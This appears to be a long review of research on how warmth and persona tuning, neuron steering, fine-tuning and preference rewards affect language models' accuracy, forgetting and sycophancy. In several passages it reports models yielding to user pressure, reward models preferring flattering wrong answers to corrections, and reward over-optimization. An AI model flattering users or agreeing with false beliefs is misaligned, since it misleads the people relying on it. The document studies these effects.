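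Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy fell the most, from 68.4% to 46.3%. On social sciences it fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. A model that had lost access to its knowledge would guess and score about 25%, so a bias towards particular wrong answer letters is a more likely cause. The researchers used the same persona, a "highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant", for the social science questions and for MMLU's miscellaneous subjects, where accuracy fell only from 74.2% to 68.0%.

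The scoring method may be responsible for the loss. Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the four answer letters without letting the model write anything. If a persona prompt makes the model most likely to begin its reply with a full sentence, the letter probabilities may no longer reflect the answer it would go on to give. The loss might be much smaller for a user who asks the same question in conversation.

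*Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas do not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions. Personas of experts in the wrong subject sometimes lowered accuracy, and personas with little knowledge often did. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* reports that a toddler persona consistently made models less accurate, while the effect of a layperson persona varied by model. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that personas matter less with today's models than people first assumed.

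Wharton concludes that personas shape style and not substance, but the toddler persona is an exception. The model still has the knowledge but gives worse answers because a toddler would not know better ones. Warmth could make answers worse in a similar way if the model represents a caring friend as someone who avoids unwelcome facts.

### Steering selected neurons

A prompt adds text that may distract the model or change how it formats its answers. Chen and colleagues avoided this by changing the activity of individual neurons. They used an existing method that compares how often each neuron is active in text showing a trait and in text showing its opposite. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the method treats the neuron as specific to that trait. While the model answers, the method raises the activation h of each neuron that promotes the target trait to

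h′ = h + α·h_ref,

where h_ref is a reference activation and α sets the strength. It also suppresses the neurons that promote the opposite trait. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary model.

The researchers steered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards the high and low ends of each Big Five trait, giving ten personas. All ten personas raised average scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, by 10.9 to 15.1 points. All ten also lowered scores on BIG-Bench Hard in all four models. Low extraversion lowered them the most, by 39.5 points. Effects on expert knowledge were less consistent.

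Opposite personalities, such as outgoing and withdrawn, should not both make a model much better at following instructions. The average effect of two opposite settings estimates what steering does regardless of direction, and half the difference between their effects estimates what the trait adds. All ten personas gain at least 10.9 points on IFEval, and the choice of persona changes the gain by at most 4.2 points, so most of the gain must come from the intervention rather than from any particular trait.

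Traits seem to matter more elsewhere. Averaged over all models and tests, high openness scored 11.2 points above low openness, and high extraversion 10.4 points above low extraversion. Chen and colleagues note that the direction of these differences matched predictions from human psychology in 14 of 19 comparisons. But the two ends of a trait involve different sets of neurons, so steering towards one end may disturb the network more than steering towards the other. The researchers compared the personas only with the unsteered model. They did not steer randomly chosen neurons by the same amount, which would have shown how much harm any disturbance of that size does.

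The unsteered scores also raise doubts about the improvement in instruction following. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.6% on IFEval and the 14B version only 41.4%, although the larger model was clearly better at reasoning, arithmetic and general knowledge. On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues measured 81.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, while Shi and colleagues published 87% for the same model. The test setup may have lowered the IFEval scores, and steering may have partly reversed this effect, for instance by changing the length or layout of the answers. In that case, steering didn't make the models better at following instructions in general.

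The effects of steering can depend on the trait. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), steering a model towards extraversion improved its teamwork and expressive skill on a test of social abilities but made it worse at managing details. Steering towards agreeableness helped it manage anger and improved its ethical competence. General disturbance alone would not produce such different effects. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) notes that earlier studies found less fluent text at extreme steering strengths, and subtracting Anthropic's persona vectors at run time lowered MMLU scores. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that the effect of steering depends strongly on context, so a result from one kind of prompt may not carry over to another.

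### Switching the personality off when it gets in the way

If a personality improves answers to some requests and worsens answers to others, a developer could apply it selectively. Hu and colleagues built PRISM, a system that does this. The model first writes questions that might suit each persona, then answers them with and without the persona prompt. It judges each pair of answers twice, with their order swapped, and keeps the persona's answer only if it wins both times. PRISM then trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce the winning answers without the prompt, and a small gate that uses the model's first layer to control when the adapter is switched on.

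With Qwen2.5-7B, the gate used the adapter for about 6% of MMLU questions and for 73% to 78% of the safety prompts. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, as expected, because the original model answered nearly all the questions. The MT-Bench average rose from 7.56 to 7.76, a gain of about one standard error. PRISM therefore protects knowledge by bypassing the persona, but the evidence that it improves conversation is weak for this model.

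Chen and colleagues propose choosing a persona for each question. Their router finds the most similar question in a reference set and recommends every persona that answered it correctly. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, the router scored 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for the best single setting. But the researchers counted a success if any recommended persona solved the new question. Two independent attempts with a 54.1% chance each would produce at least one correct answer 79% of the time, so the extra attempts could explain the whole gain. Even with this advantage, the router did worse than the ordinary model on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard.

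*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, in which the model predicts how strongly to steer each trait before every reply. MMLU scores stayed within a point of the originals in three models, and TruthfulQA scores stayed level or rose by 2 to 3 points. The system applied almost no steering on MMLU, so the MMLU result shows that a model can reduce steering for exam questions, but not that steering is harmless.

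Real conversations are harder to sort. An upset user who states a false belief while asking a factual question needs kindness and a correction in the same reply, and a switch that turns the personality on or off for each message can't provide both.

### Larger and newer models

Some of these losses shrink as models grow. When Chen and colleagues steered five sizes of Qwen2.5, the effects on reasoning and arithmetic peaked at 7 billion parameters and were close to noise at 14 billion. But the comparison included only one 14-billion-parameter model, and the same steering strength may disturb a larger network less. The effects on instruction following persisted at every size.

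Oxford's warm prompt still lowered the scores of models with 32 and 70 billion parameters by up to 14 and 12 points respectively, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. The logic puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard involve no user to please, whereas the largest losses under Oxford's prompt occurred when a user had stated a wrong answer. A larger model may be better at ignoring an irrelevant personality without being any better at contradicting a user.

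In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used current models in 500 scenarios. In each, a simulated user sends five messages and presses for a particular answer. A language model then scores the conversation separately for sycophancy and for whether the replies acknowledge the user's feelings accurately and respectfully. In their example, a frustrated team lead suspects, without evidence, that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A reply can sympathise with the team lead and still pass the sycophancy test, as long as it says that nothing proves intent.

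Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give in to the user. When instructed to put accuracy first, they overcorrected and became cold or dismissive. The failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that another model had failed. That selection doesn't explain why the accuracy instruction made replies colder. Even in current models, a prompt that changes honesty can also change warmth. But this result doesn't show whether asking a current model for warmth still makes it get facts wrong.

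## Forgetting and the alignment tax in post-training generally

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a model is retrained. Studies of it give some idea of how much damage to expect from personality tuning simply because it retrains the model. Researchers typically retrain a model on mathematics, tool use or human preferences, then measure which of its other abilities have got worse.

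### Why training on one task can damage another

A network uses the same weights for many tasks. For each task, the gradient lists how fast the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rises as each weight increases. A training step on task A subtracts η times A's gradient, gA, from the weights, where η is the learning rate. If gB is the gradient for another task B, a small step changes B's loss by about

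−η(gA · gB).

Suppose a model has two weights, the loss gradients for tasks A and B are gA = (3, 1) and gB = (−1, 2), and the learning rate is η = 0.1. The dot product of the gradients is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, so a gradient step on A raises B's loss by about 0.1 while lowering A's by about 1. The conflict comes from the first weight, because lowering it reduces A's loss but increases B's. If gB were (1, 2) instead, the same step would lower B's loss by about 0.5, so training on one task can also improve another.

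If the model has already learned B about as well as it can, gB is close to zero and the formula predicts almost no change. The damage then comes from the curvature of B's loss and grows with the square of the distance the weights move. Shi and colleagues trained roughly five times as heavily as Ibrahim and colleagues, which by this rule would do 25 times as much damage if all the steps pointed the same way and 10 times as much if they pointed in random directions. This is only a rough guide, because the models and data also differed.

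### The alignment tax

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of the worry that alignment imposes a "tax", making a model weaker than an unaligned one. It was close to a test of personality, because it put fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each test question. On Python problems, this prompt lowered small models' scores but raised those of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly at every size, though changes in the test's formatting affected them far more. Askell's team warned that more intensive methods might still weaken models.

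OpenAI found such a cost when it trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. After SFT, they used RL to maximise

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)].

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the model's answer, π is the model in training, π₀ is a copy from before RL, and E means an average. The r and β terms are the usual reward and KL penalty. The penalty subtracts 2.3β from the reward for an answer that is ten times as probable under π as under π₀. The log of this probability ratio, averaged over the model's own answers, is the KL divergence. In the last term, z is a passage of pretraining text, and γ sets how strongly training rewards the model for continuing to predict such text.

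The table shows scores for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. In the "with examples" rows, the prompt included some solved questions.

| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RL, γ = 0 | After RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
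| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

SQuADv2 and DROP score an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer, so a chatty reply loses points even when it is right. SFT lowered the DROP score by 12 points, but the loss disappeared when the prompt included examples. The model could evidently still understand the passages and had mostly changed how it answered. RL still lowered scores by 18 points on SQuADv2 and 8 on DROP when the prompt included examples. But RL also raised the share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 25% to 75%, or to 69% when OpenAI mixed in pretraining text.

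Mixing in pretraining text repaired the losses with little reduction in reward. Strengthening the KL penalty was less effective. When OpenAI raised its coefficient, β, to 100 times the default value on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the reading scores still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

### Weight averaging and LoRA

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared several remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B. They first tuned the model on ShareGPT conversations and used the result as their baseline, so their figures exclude any damage from that tuning. They then had the model generate 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, trained it on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest, and repeated the process. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, while commonsense scores rose at first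 and then fell.

The best remedy was also one of the simplest. If θ₀ stands for the weights before RL and θ for the weights after it, weight averaging uses

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ,

with α between 0 and 1. For a given reward, this preserved more of the other abilities than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, LoRA and a KL penalty. Curvature offers one explanation. If the loss on the old tasks rises with the square of the distance, and the loss on the new task falls along a similar curve, a model halfway between the two keeps 75% of the gain and suffers 25% of the damage. Lin's team favour another explanation, that the two sets of weights rely on partly different features, which are less likely to fail together.

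Lin's team got less encouraging results from data mixing than OpenAI did. Even with four times as much pretraining text as RL data, mixing beat averaging only on reading comprehension, perhaps because the sample still covered only a tiny part of the model's pretraining data. The benefits of averaging can also be modest. When the team applied a refined version to Zephyr-7B-β, a published chat model trained with DPO, its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its commonsense score hardly changed.

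LoRA limits forgetting by limiting how the weights can change. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming or mathematics and measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming exercises, a rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9% on those tests and the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4%. The rank-64 model was worse at programming, but a rank-256 model matched full fine-tuning at programming and still forgot less. After training on mathematics, LoRA's advantage on the tests largely disappeared, with final averages of 56.7% for LoRA and 55.9% for full fine-tuning.

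LoRA therefore does not reliably prevent forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that at high learning rates it can cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA substantially reduced performance on earlier tasks, and that adding a penalty on harmful weight changes recovered about 4 points. In the Oxford experiment, Mistral-Small, which Ibrahim and colleagues trained with LoRA, had the worst losses on plain questions. GPT-4o, whose parameters all changed, had smaller losses.

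### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

SFT can cause much more forgetting than RL when both teach a model the same skill. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They trained some with SFT and others with GRPO, an RL method in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training compares each answer's reward with the others'. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and IFEval. As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on these benchmarks barely changed. Scores fell much more for SFT models with similar gains, especially after training on mathematics.

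Shenfeld's team attributes the difference to on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it has just written. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one wording 50% of the time, correctly in another wording 10% of the time, and wrongly 40% of the time. RL removes the wrong answers and can leave the two correct wordings in their original five-to-one ratio. The new model's KL divergence from the original is then log(1/0.6), or about 0.5. If the SFT examples all use the rarer wording, a model that learns to match them is equally accurate, but its KL divergence is log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. Shenfeld's team proved, under simplifying assumptions, that RL with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the fully correct solution closest to the starting model.

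To find out what predicts forgetting, they trained a small image network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, then retrained it only to tell odd digits from even ones. KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

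Another test suggests that RL is not essential for limiting forgetting. When Shenfeld's team gave the small network SFT labels chosen to be as close as possible to its existing answers, it forgot even less than with RL. They also tested a 2025 proposal by Lai and colleagues that RL benefits from learning what to avoid. An on-policy method that ignored wrong answers did about as well as GRPO. A method that learned from both correct and incorrect answers written by other models forgot about as much as SFT.

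In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. RL's advantage therefore doesn't come mainly from the explicit penalty.

One of their results fits the theory poorly. They also trained each model by SFT on its own correct answers, collected once at the start, and this caused significantly more forgetting than RL for a similar gain on the new task. By the reasoning above, it should have caused about as little forgetting as RL, because those answers define the closest fully correct solution. It probably caused more because a fixed set contains only a sample of what the model might say, and repeated training drives the model towards those particular answers. Collecting new answers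 at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced the forgetting.

In the proposed warmth experiment, each model would start from its own replies. This should reduce the damage from retraining but won't remove it, so the experiment would still need the version trained on neutral paraphrases.

### What SFT and RL aim for

SFT and RL also have different mathematical objectives. KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), is the average of log(P/Q) over samples from P, so it depends on which distribution is P. SFT minimises it with the training data as P, while RL in effect minimises it with the model as P. According to Lambert, the key difference is which distribution the samples come from. SFT has to raise the probability of every example in the data, even those the model would be unlikely to write, whereas RL adjusts the probabilities of outputs the model already produces.

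*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. The best fit to the SFT data gives the old behaviour a probability equal to its share of the data, which is zero if the data contain only the new behaviour. RL keeps the old behaviour without training examples of it, provided that the RL target includes that behaviour.

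The result depends largely on that condition. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the target for RL in this comparison includes the old behaviour and the target for SFT does not, so the result reflects the targets as well as the methods. Real assistants also behave differently depending on the prompt, so training only on friendly chat won't reduce the probability of doing arithmetic to zero when a user asks for a sum. The theory does explain why a small share of mathematics or factual questions in the training data might protect those skills.

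### Reinforcement learning can forget too

Later experiments have mostly confirmed that SFT causes more forgetting than RL. *GFT* (2026) found that SFT on mathematics badly damaged a small Qwen model's performance on other arithmetic problems, while GRPO largely preserved it. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the internals of Qwen2.5-3B after training on science questions. RL preserved more of the model's original circuits (groups of components that work together on a task) than SFT did, but the model learned the new task more slowly under RL.

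In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute the stronger claim that RL causes almost no forgetting. They argue that earlier studies used old or narrow tests, some of which the models might have seen in pretraining. They trained Qwen3-VL, which handles both images and text, on five recent tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives average percentage accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter version. GSPO is a newer method related to GRPO, and CPO is the method Luo's team propose.

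| Training | Each task, just after learning it | All five tasks, at the end | Eleven other tests (59.5 before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

GRPO lost 11 points on the five tasks and 6 on the other tests, while SFT lost about twice as much on both. These results support the finding that RL is safer than SFT, but GRPO's losses are too large to call RL safe. Training on five unrelated tasks in sequence is a harsher test than one round of tuning, though it is closer to a company's pipeline, in which personality training may be one of many stages.

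Luo's team think that the usual KL penalty looks in the wrong place. It measures how much the model has changed on the new task, whereas forgetting depends on how much it has changed on the old ones. They prove that the loss on an old task is at most

B√(HD/2),

where B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With scores between 0 and 1, answers of up to 200 tokens and D = 0.0001, accuracy can fall by at most 10 points. If answers can run to 20,000 tokens, the same drift per token gives a limit of 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

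This argument may explain why OpenAI couldn't restore GPT-3's reading scores with a stronger penalty. The penalty applied to customers' prompts, but the losses were on reading tests. A developer who tunes a model's tone with a KL penalty on casual chat would have the same problem, because the penalty doesn't directly limit changes to medical answers. In Luo's experiments, models of all three sizes learned less with the penalty, and it didn't reliably improve their final accuracy, though it raised GRPO's final average from 48.5% to 52.2% at 4 billion parameters.

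CPO needs no data from earlier tasks. It identifies the weights that changed most during those tasks and penalises further changes to them. When Luo's team instead protected the same number of randomly chosen weights, final accuracy was only 56.2%, so it matters which weights are protected.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

KL divergence on the new task may not predict forgetting reliably enough for a developer to monitor it alone during personality training and stop when it rises too high. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared KL divergence with forgetting in Qwen and Llama models that had learned new facts. On one dataset, more divergence went with more forgetting of instruction following and mathematics, as expected, but on a biomedical dataset it often went with less forgetting. Each correlation used only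 six models, so none is very reliable.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well. Old skills declined as KL divergence grew with evolution strategies, but with GRPO, performance on the old task stayed stable across a wide range of divergences. A high KL divergence might therefore indicate serious damage after one kind of training but very little after another.

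KL divergence is also difficult to use for personality training because it counts every change in token probabilities, so a new greeting can count as much as a new fact. A large value after warmth training might mean only that the training worked.

### Learning from a prompted copy

Personality tuning often lacks a reward that a program can check, which makes RL harder to use. Self-distillation doesn't need such a reward because it uses the model as its own teacher. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives one copy of the model an expert's demonstration and trains a second copy, which doesn't see the demonstration, to match the first copy's predictions. The training is on-policy because the second copy generates the answers. Models trained this way learned new tasks better than models trained with SFT and forgot substantially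 less.

The same idea suits personality training well. A developer could give the teacher a prompt to be warm and train the learner to respond that way without the prompt. Askell's team did something similar in 2021 with their fourteen conversations, although they trained on ordinary text instead of the learner's own answers. The trained model behaved much like the prompted one and also had a small drop in performance on Lambada.

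Researchers have reported conflicting results on whether self-distillation limits forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model on programming problems with SDPO, a self-distillation variant, and reports a better balance between learning and forgetting than with GRPO. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on new tasks with SDPO forgot more than those trained with GRPO and sometimes collapsed, because teacher and learner reinforced each other's quirks. They conclude that the method works when the teacher's targets are stable and its guidance on individual tokens is reliable. Using a fixed copy of the model with a fixed warmth prompt as the teacher would keep the targets stable, but it would also pass on any errors the prompt causes.

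### Reasoning models

Models that reason at length before answering could lose more from retraining. Researchers call the loss of reasoning ability from safety training the "safety tax". *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, and attributes the whole drop to that training. This is a reasonable way to measure the loss, but it doesn't identify the cause. A model might lose just as much from training on equally short answers about gardening, which is why the warmth dispute needed a no-tone control.

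The proposed remedies suggest that the form of the training answers matters. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several. Some researchers build safety examples from a reasoning model's own filtered reasoning, and others freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning. One study found a better balance when the safety examples contained shorter reasoning. Conversely, training on reasoning examples can weaken a model's safeguards. SAVeR² begins with SFT on reasoning about safety, then selects moderately difficult examples and finishes with RL on checkable rewards.

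These findings fit the large drop in DeepSeek's GSM8K score after Shi and colleagues trained it on ChatGPT's old replies. Training a reasoning model to be friendlier would probably do less harm if the training examples included the model's own reasoning and changed only the final reply.

### What this predicts for personality tuning

A model can learn mathematics without changing its usual wording, but it has to change its wording to become warmer, so it must move some minimum distance from the original model. Suppose raters would call 5% of a model's replies warm. The closest model that is always warm gives only those replies, in the same relative proportions, and its KL divergence from the original is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. If half the replies were already warm, the divergence would be 0.7. Making a neutral assistant slightly friendlier should therefore harm its other abilities less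 than making it effusive.

Even this closest warm model could be less accurate than the original. If the original is right in 80% of all replies but only 70% of its warm ones, the tuned model will be right 70% of the time without having forgotten anything. On-policy training reduces forgetting, but it preserves any link between warmth and error that the model already has, and Ibrahim and colleagues suspect there is one. Rewarding only replies that are both warm and correct should weaken the link, as long as the reward doesn't give too much weight to charm.

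Imitating another model's replies should do more damage, and both warmth studies trained their open models this way. Shi and colleagues' results mostly fit this prediction. Their no-tone models got worse overall, while RL that rewarded empathy left arithmetic intact, although TriviaQA scores fell.

The Oxford results fit less well. The cold replies were also rewrites by another model, yet training on them did little harm and sometimes improved accuracy. Mistral-Small's MMLU score also stayed the same despite its losses on other tests, whereas the studies of forgetting found losses on this kind of multiple-choice test.

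Distance from the original model might still explain why the warm models made more errors than the cold ones. Most assistants are already fairly direct, so the cold replies may have been closer to what the models would have written anyway and required less change to learn. Ibrahim and colleagues could check this by measuring how far each warm and cold model had moved from its original. They could also produce warm and cold versions at the same KL divergence by scaling the LoRA matrices up or down, which amounts to weight averaging. If the warm versions still made more errors, distance alone could not explain the difference.

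## What preference rewards teach: agreement, length and unwarranted confidence

Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but if its rewards come from people's preferences, a pleasing wrong answer may receive a higher reward than a correct one.

### How a wrong answer can outscore a right one

A reward model gives each answer a score r, and the gap between two scores predicts which answer a rater will choose:

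P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the pairs. Each step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, and the step is larger when the prediction was worse. A pair with equal scores pushes them apart ten times as hard as a pair in which the chosen answer already had a 95% chance of winning.

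A reward model learns from which answers raters choose, not why, so if they choose partly for accuracy and partly for friendliness, both raise the same score. Suppose raters are comparing answers about whether to take antibiotics for a cold. They choose the friendlier of two equally accurate answers 75% of the time, but the correct one of two equally friendly answers only 65% of the time, because many raters don't know which is correct. If the two effects add, friendliness is worth log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 points and correctness log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. A friendly answer that recommends antibiotics then scores 0.48 points higher than a blunt one that correctly advises against them, and the reward model predicts that 62% of raters would choose the wrong answer.

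An answer that is both friendly and correct scores 1.72, so the reward doesn't require a model to give up accuracy. The risk that it will is greatest when the truth is unwelcome, because even a kindly worded correction may then seem less friendly than agreement. If raters were skilled enough to spot the error 80% of the time, correctness would add 1.39 points and the blunt answer would score higher than the friendly but wrong one.

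RL can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. Suppose a friendly wrong answer scores 0.48 higher than a blunt correct one. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the ideal tuned model multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one by e^(0.48/0.1), or about 120. A model that used to give the correct answer ten times as often as the wrong one would now give the wrong answer about twelve times as often as the correct one.

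### What human raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such preferences in real data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted the preference formula, with a weight for each feature. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

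Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. But no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, compared with 25 for friendliness in the example.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues later showed that much of the preference for agreement in such data occurs when the user is right. The preference also depends on who is rating. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer by 7.8 points when the stakes were low and by 16.3 when they were high. In HH-RLHF, the margin fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rose. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, while the HH-RLHF raters were paid workers imagining they had written the requests. People with a personal stake may want more reassurance, though the two datasets differ in many other ways.

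Most preference data can't separate agreement from a friendly tone. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, one of which varied the two independently. Its 804 participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Each read a reply that either took their side or did not, in either a neutral or a warm style. GPT-4o produced the warm replies by rewriting the neutral ones in the tone of a close friend while keeping the content the same (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint).

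Across the three experiments, people rated sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. Where the researchers compared trust and willingness to return, people trusted the sycophantic adviser more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. The warm style had no significant effect on quality ratings. The only significant result involving style was that its effect on moral trust depended on whether the reply was sycophantic.

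These results suggest that ratings could teach a model to agree with users even if its developer never tried to make it warm. This is a practical concern because the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up. The results also suggest that people don't reward warmth itself, though each combination of content and style had only about 200 participants, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

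The size of the preference for sycophancy is harder to interpret. In the live-chat experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The non-sycophantic chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may prefer flattery to that kind of criticism and still prefer balanced advice to both. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition, partly because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews other experiments in which users rated sycophantic replies as better and the models that wrote them as less biased.

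Rewarding a friendly tone could still encourage agreement if the two often occur together in the answers that raters compare. In *MATE* (2025), a self-critique step made a model's replies much more colloquial, and markers of agreement became 72% more frequent. If a reward model is trained on such replies, its training data contain little evidence of whether raters preferred the tone or the agreement.

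### Where reward models depart from people

A reward model can also exaggerate people's preferences, or acquire preferences they don't have. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* with five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite 100 answers to exaggerate it, then rewrite them again to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite with an original, so that both answers would carry any side effects of rewriting. Three people and four open reward models judged each pair.

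The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the rate was above 50%, which is worse than chance. The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but most people also preferred it, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of these pairs. People therefore largely share the reward models' preference for lists but mostly don't share their preference for jargon.

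The reward models' training data may explain some of this. When only one answer in a pair used a list, the original raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.18 points under the preference formula. The reward models favoured jargon far more strongly than that, perhaps because it appeared alongside other qualities that raters liked.

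The reward models favored flattery no more than people did, but general-purpose language models acting as judges favored it more. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with a judge like these could teach a model to flatter users who don't want flattery.

Bharadwaj's team then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had one of the five features. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But for flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because these reward models had already favoured it less than people did. Checking for a bias before training against it can prevent this kind of overcorrection.

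Sharma's team tested the case in the worked example more directly, with the reward model used to train Claude 2. In each of 266 prompts, a user stated a misconception. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary training, because the team had picked each sycophantic reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Human raters without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

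### Style on public leaderboards

Similar biases can affect how developers compare finished models. Chatbot Arena ranks models by applying the preference formula to users' votes, with one score per model instead of one per answer. The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026) warns that some of the site's users may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully.

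In 2024, Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang described a correction for Chatbot Arena called style control. It adds terms for style to the formula:

P(A's answer wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …).

Here s is a model's underlying strength, and each d is a difference between the two answers, such as length or the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Each γ is the value voters place on that difference, estimated from all the votes. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a difference of 0.41 points, and the length of A's answers accounts for 0.30 of those points. Style control removes the 0.30 points, which lowers A's expected share of the votes to 53%.

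When this correction controls for length, it can remove real quality along with padding, because longer answers sometimes contain more useful information. It also adjusts only for measured features, so correcting for the number of headings does not correct for charm or agreement.

Llama 4 Maverick illustrates the second limit. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The public version ranked 32nd when the site added it. Style control lowered the experimental version only to fifth place, so length and formatting explain little of its success. Its chatty tone, which style control doesn't adjust for, may explain more. The experimental version may also have been better in other ways, so the gap between the two versions doesn't measure how much voters value charm. The gap does show that a developer can't infer a model's rank from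 the rank of a version tuned to please voters.

### Optimising too hard

Even a good reward model only approximates what people want. As training pushes an assistant towards higher scores, the assistant increasingly gives answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

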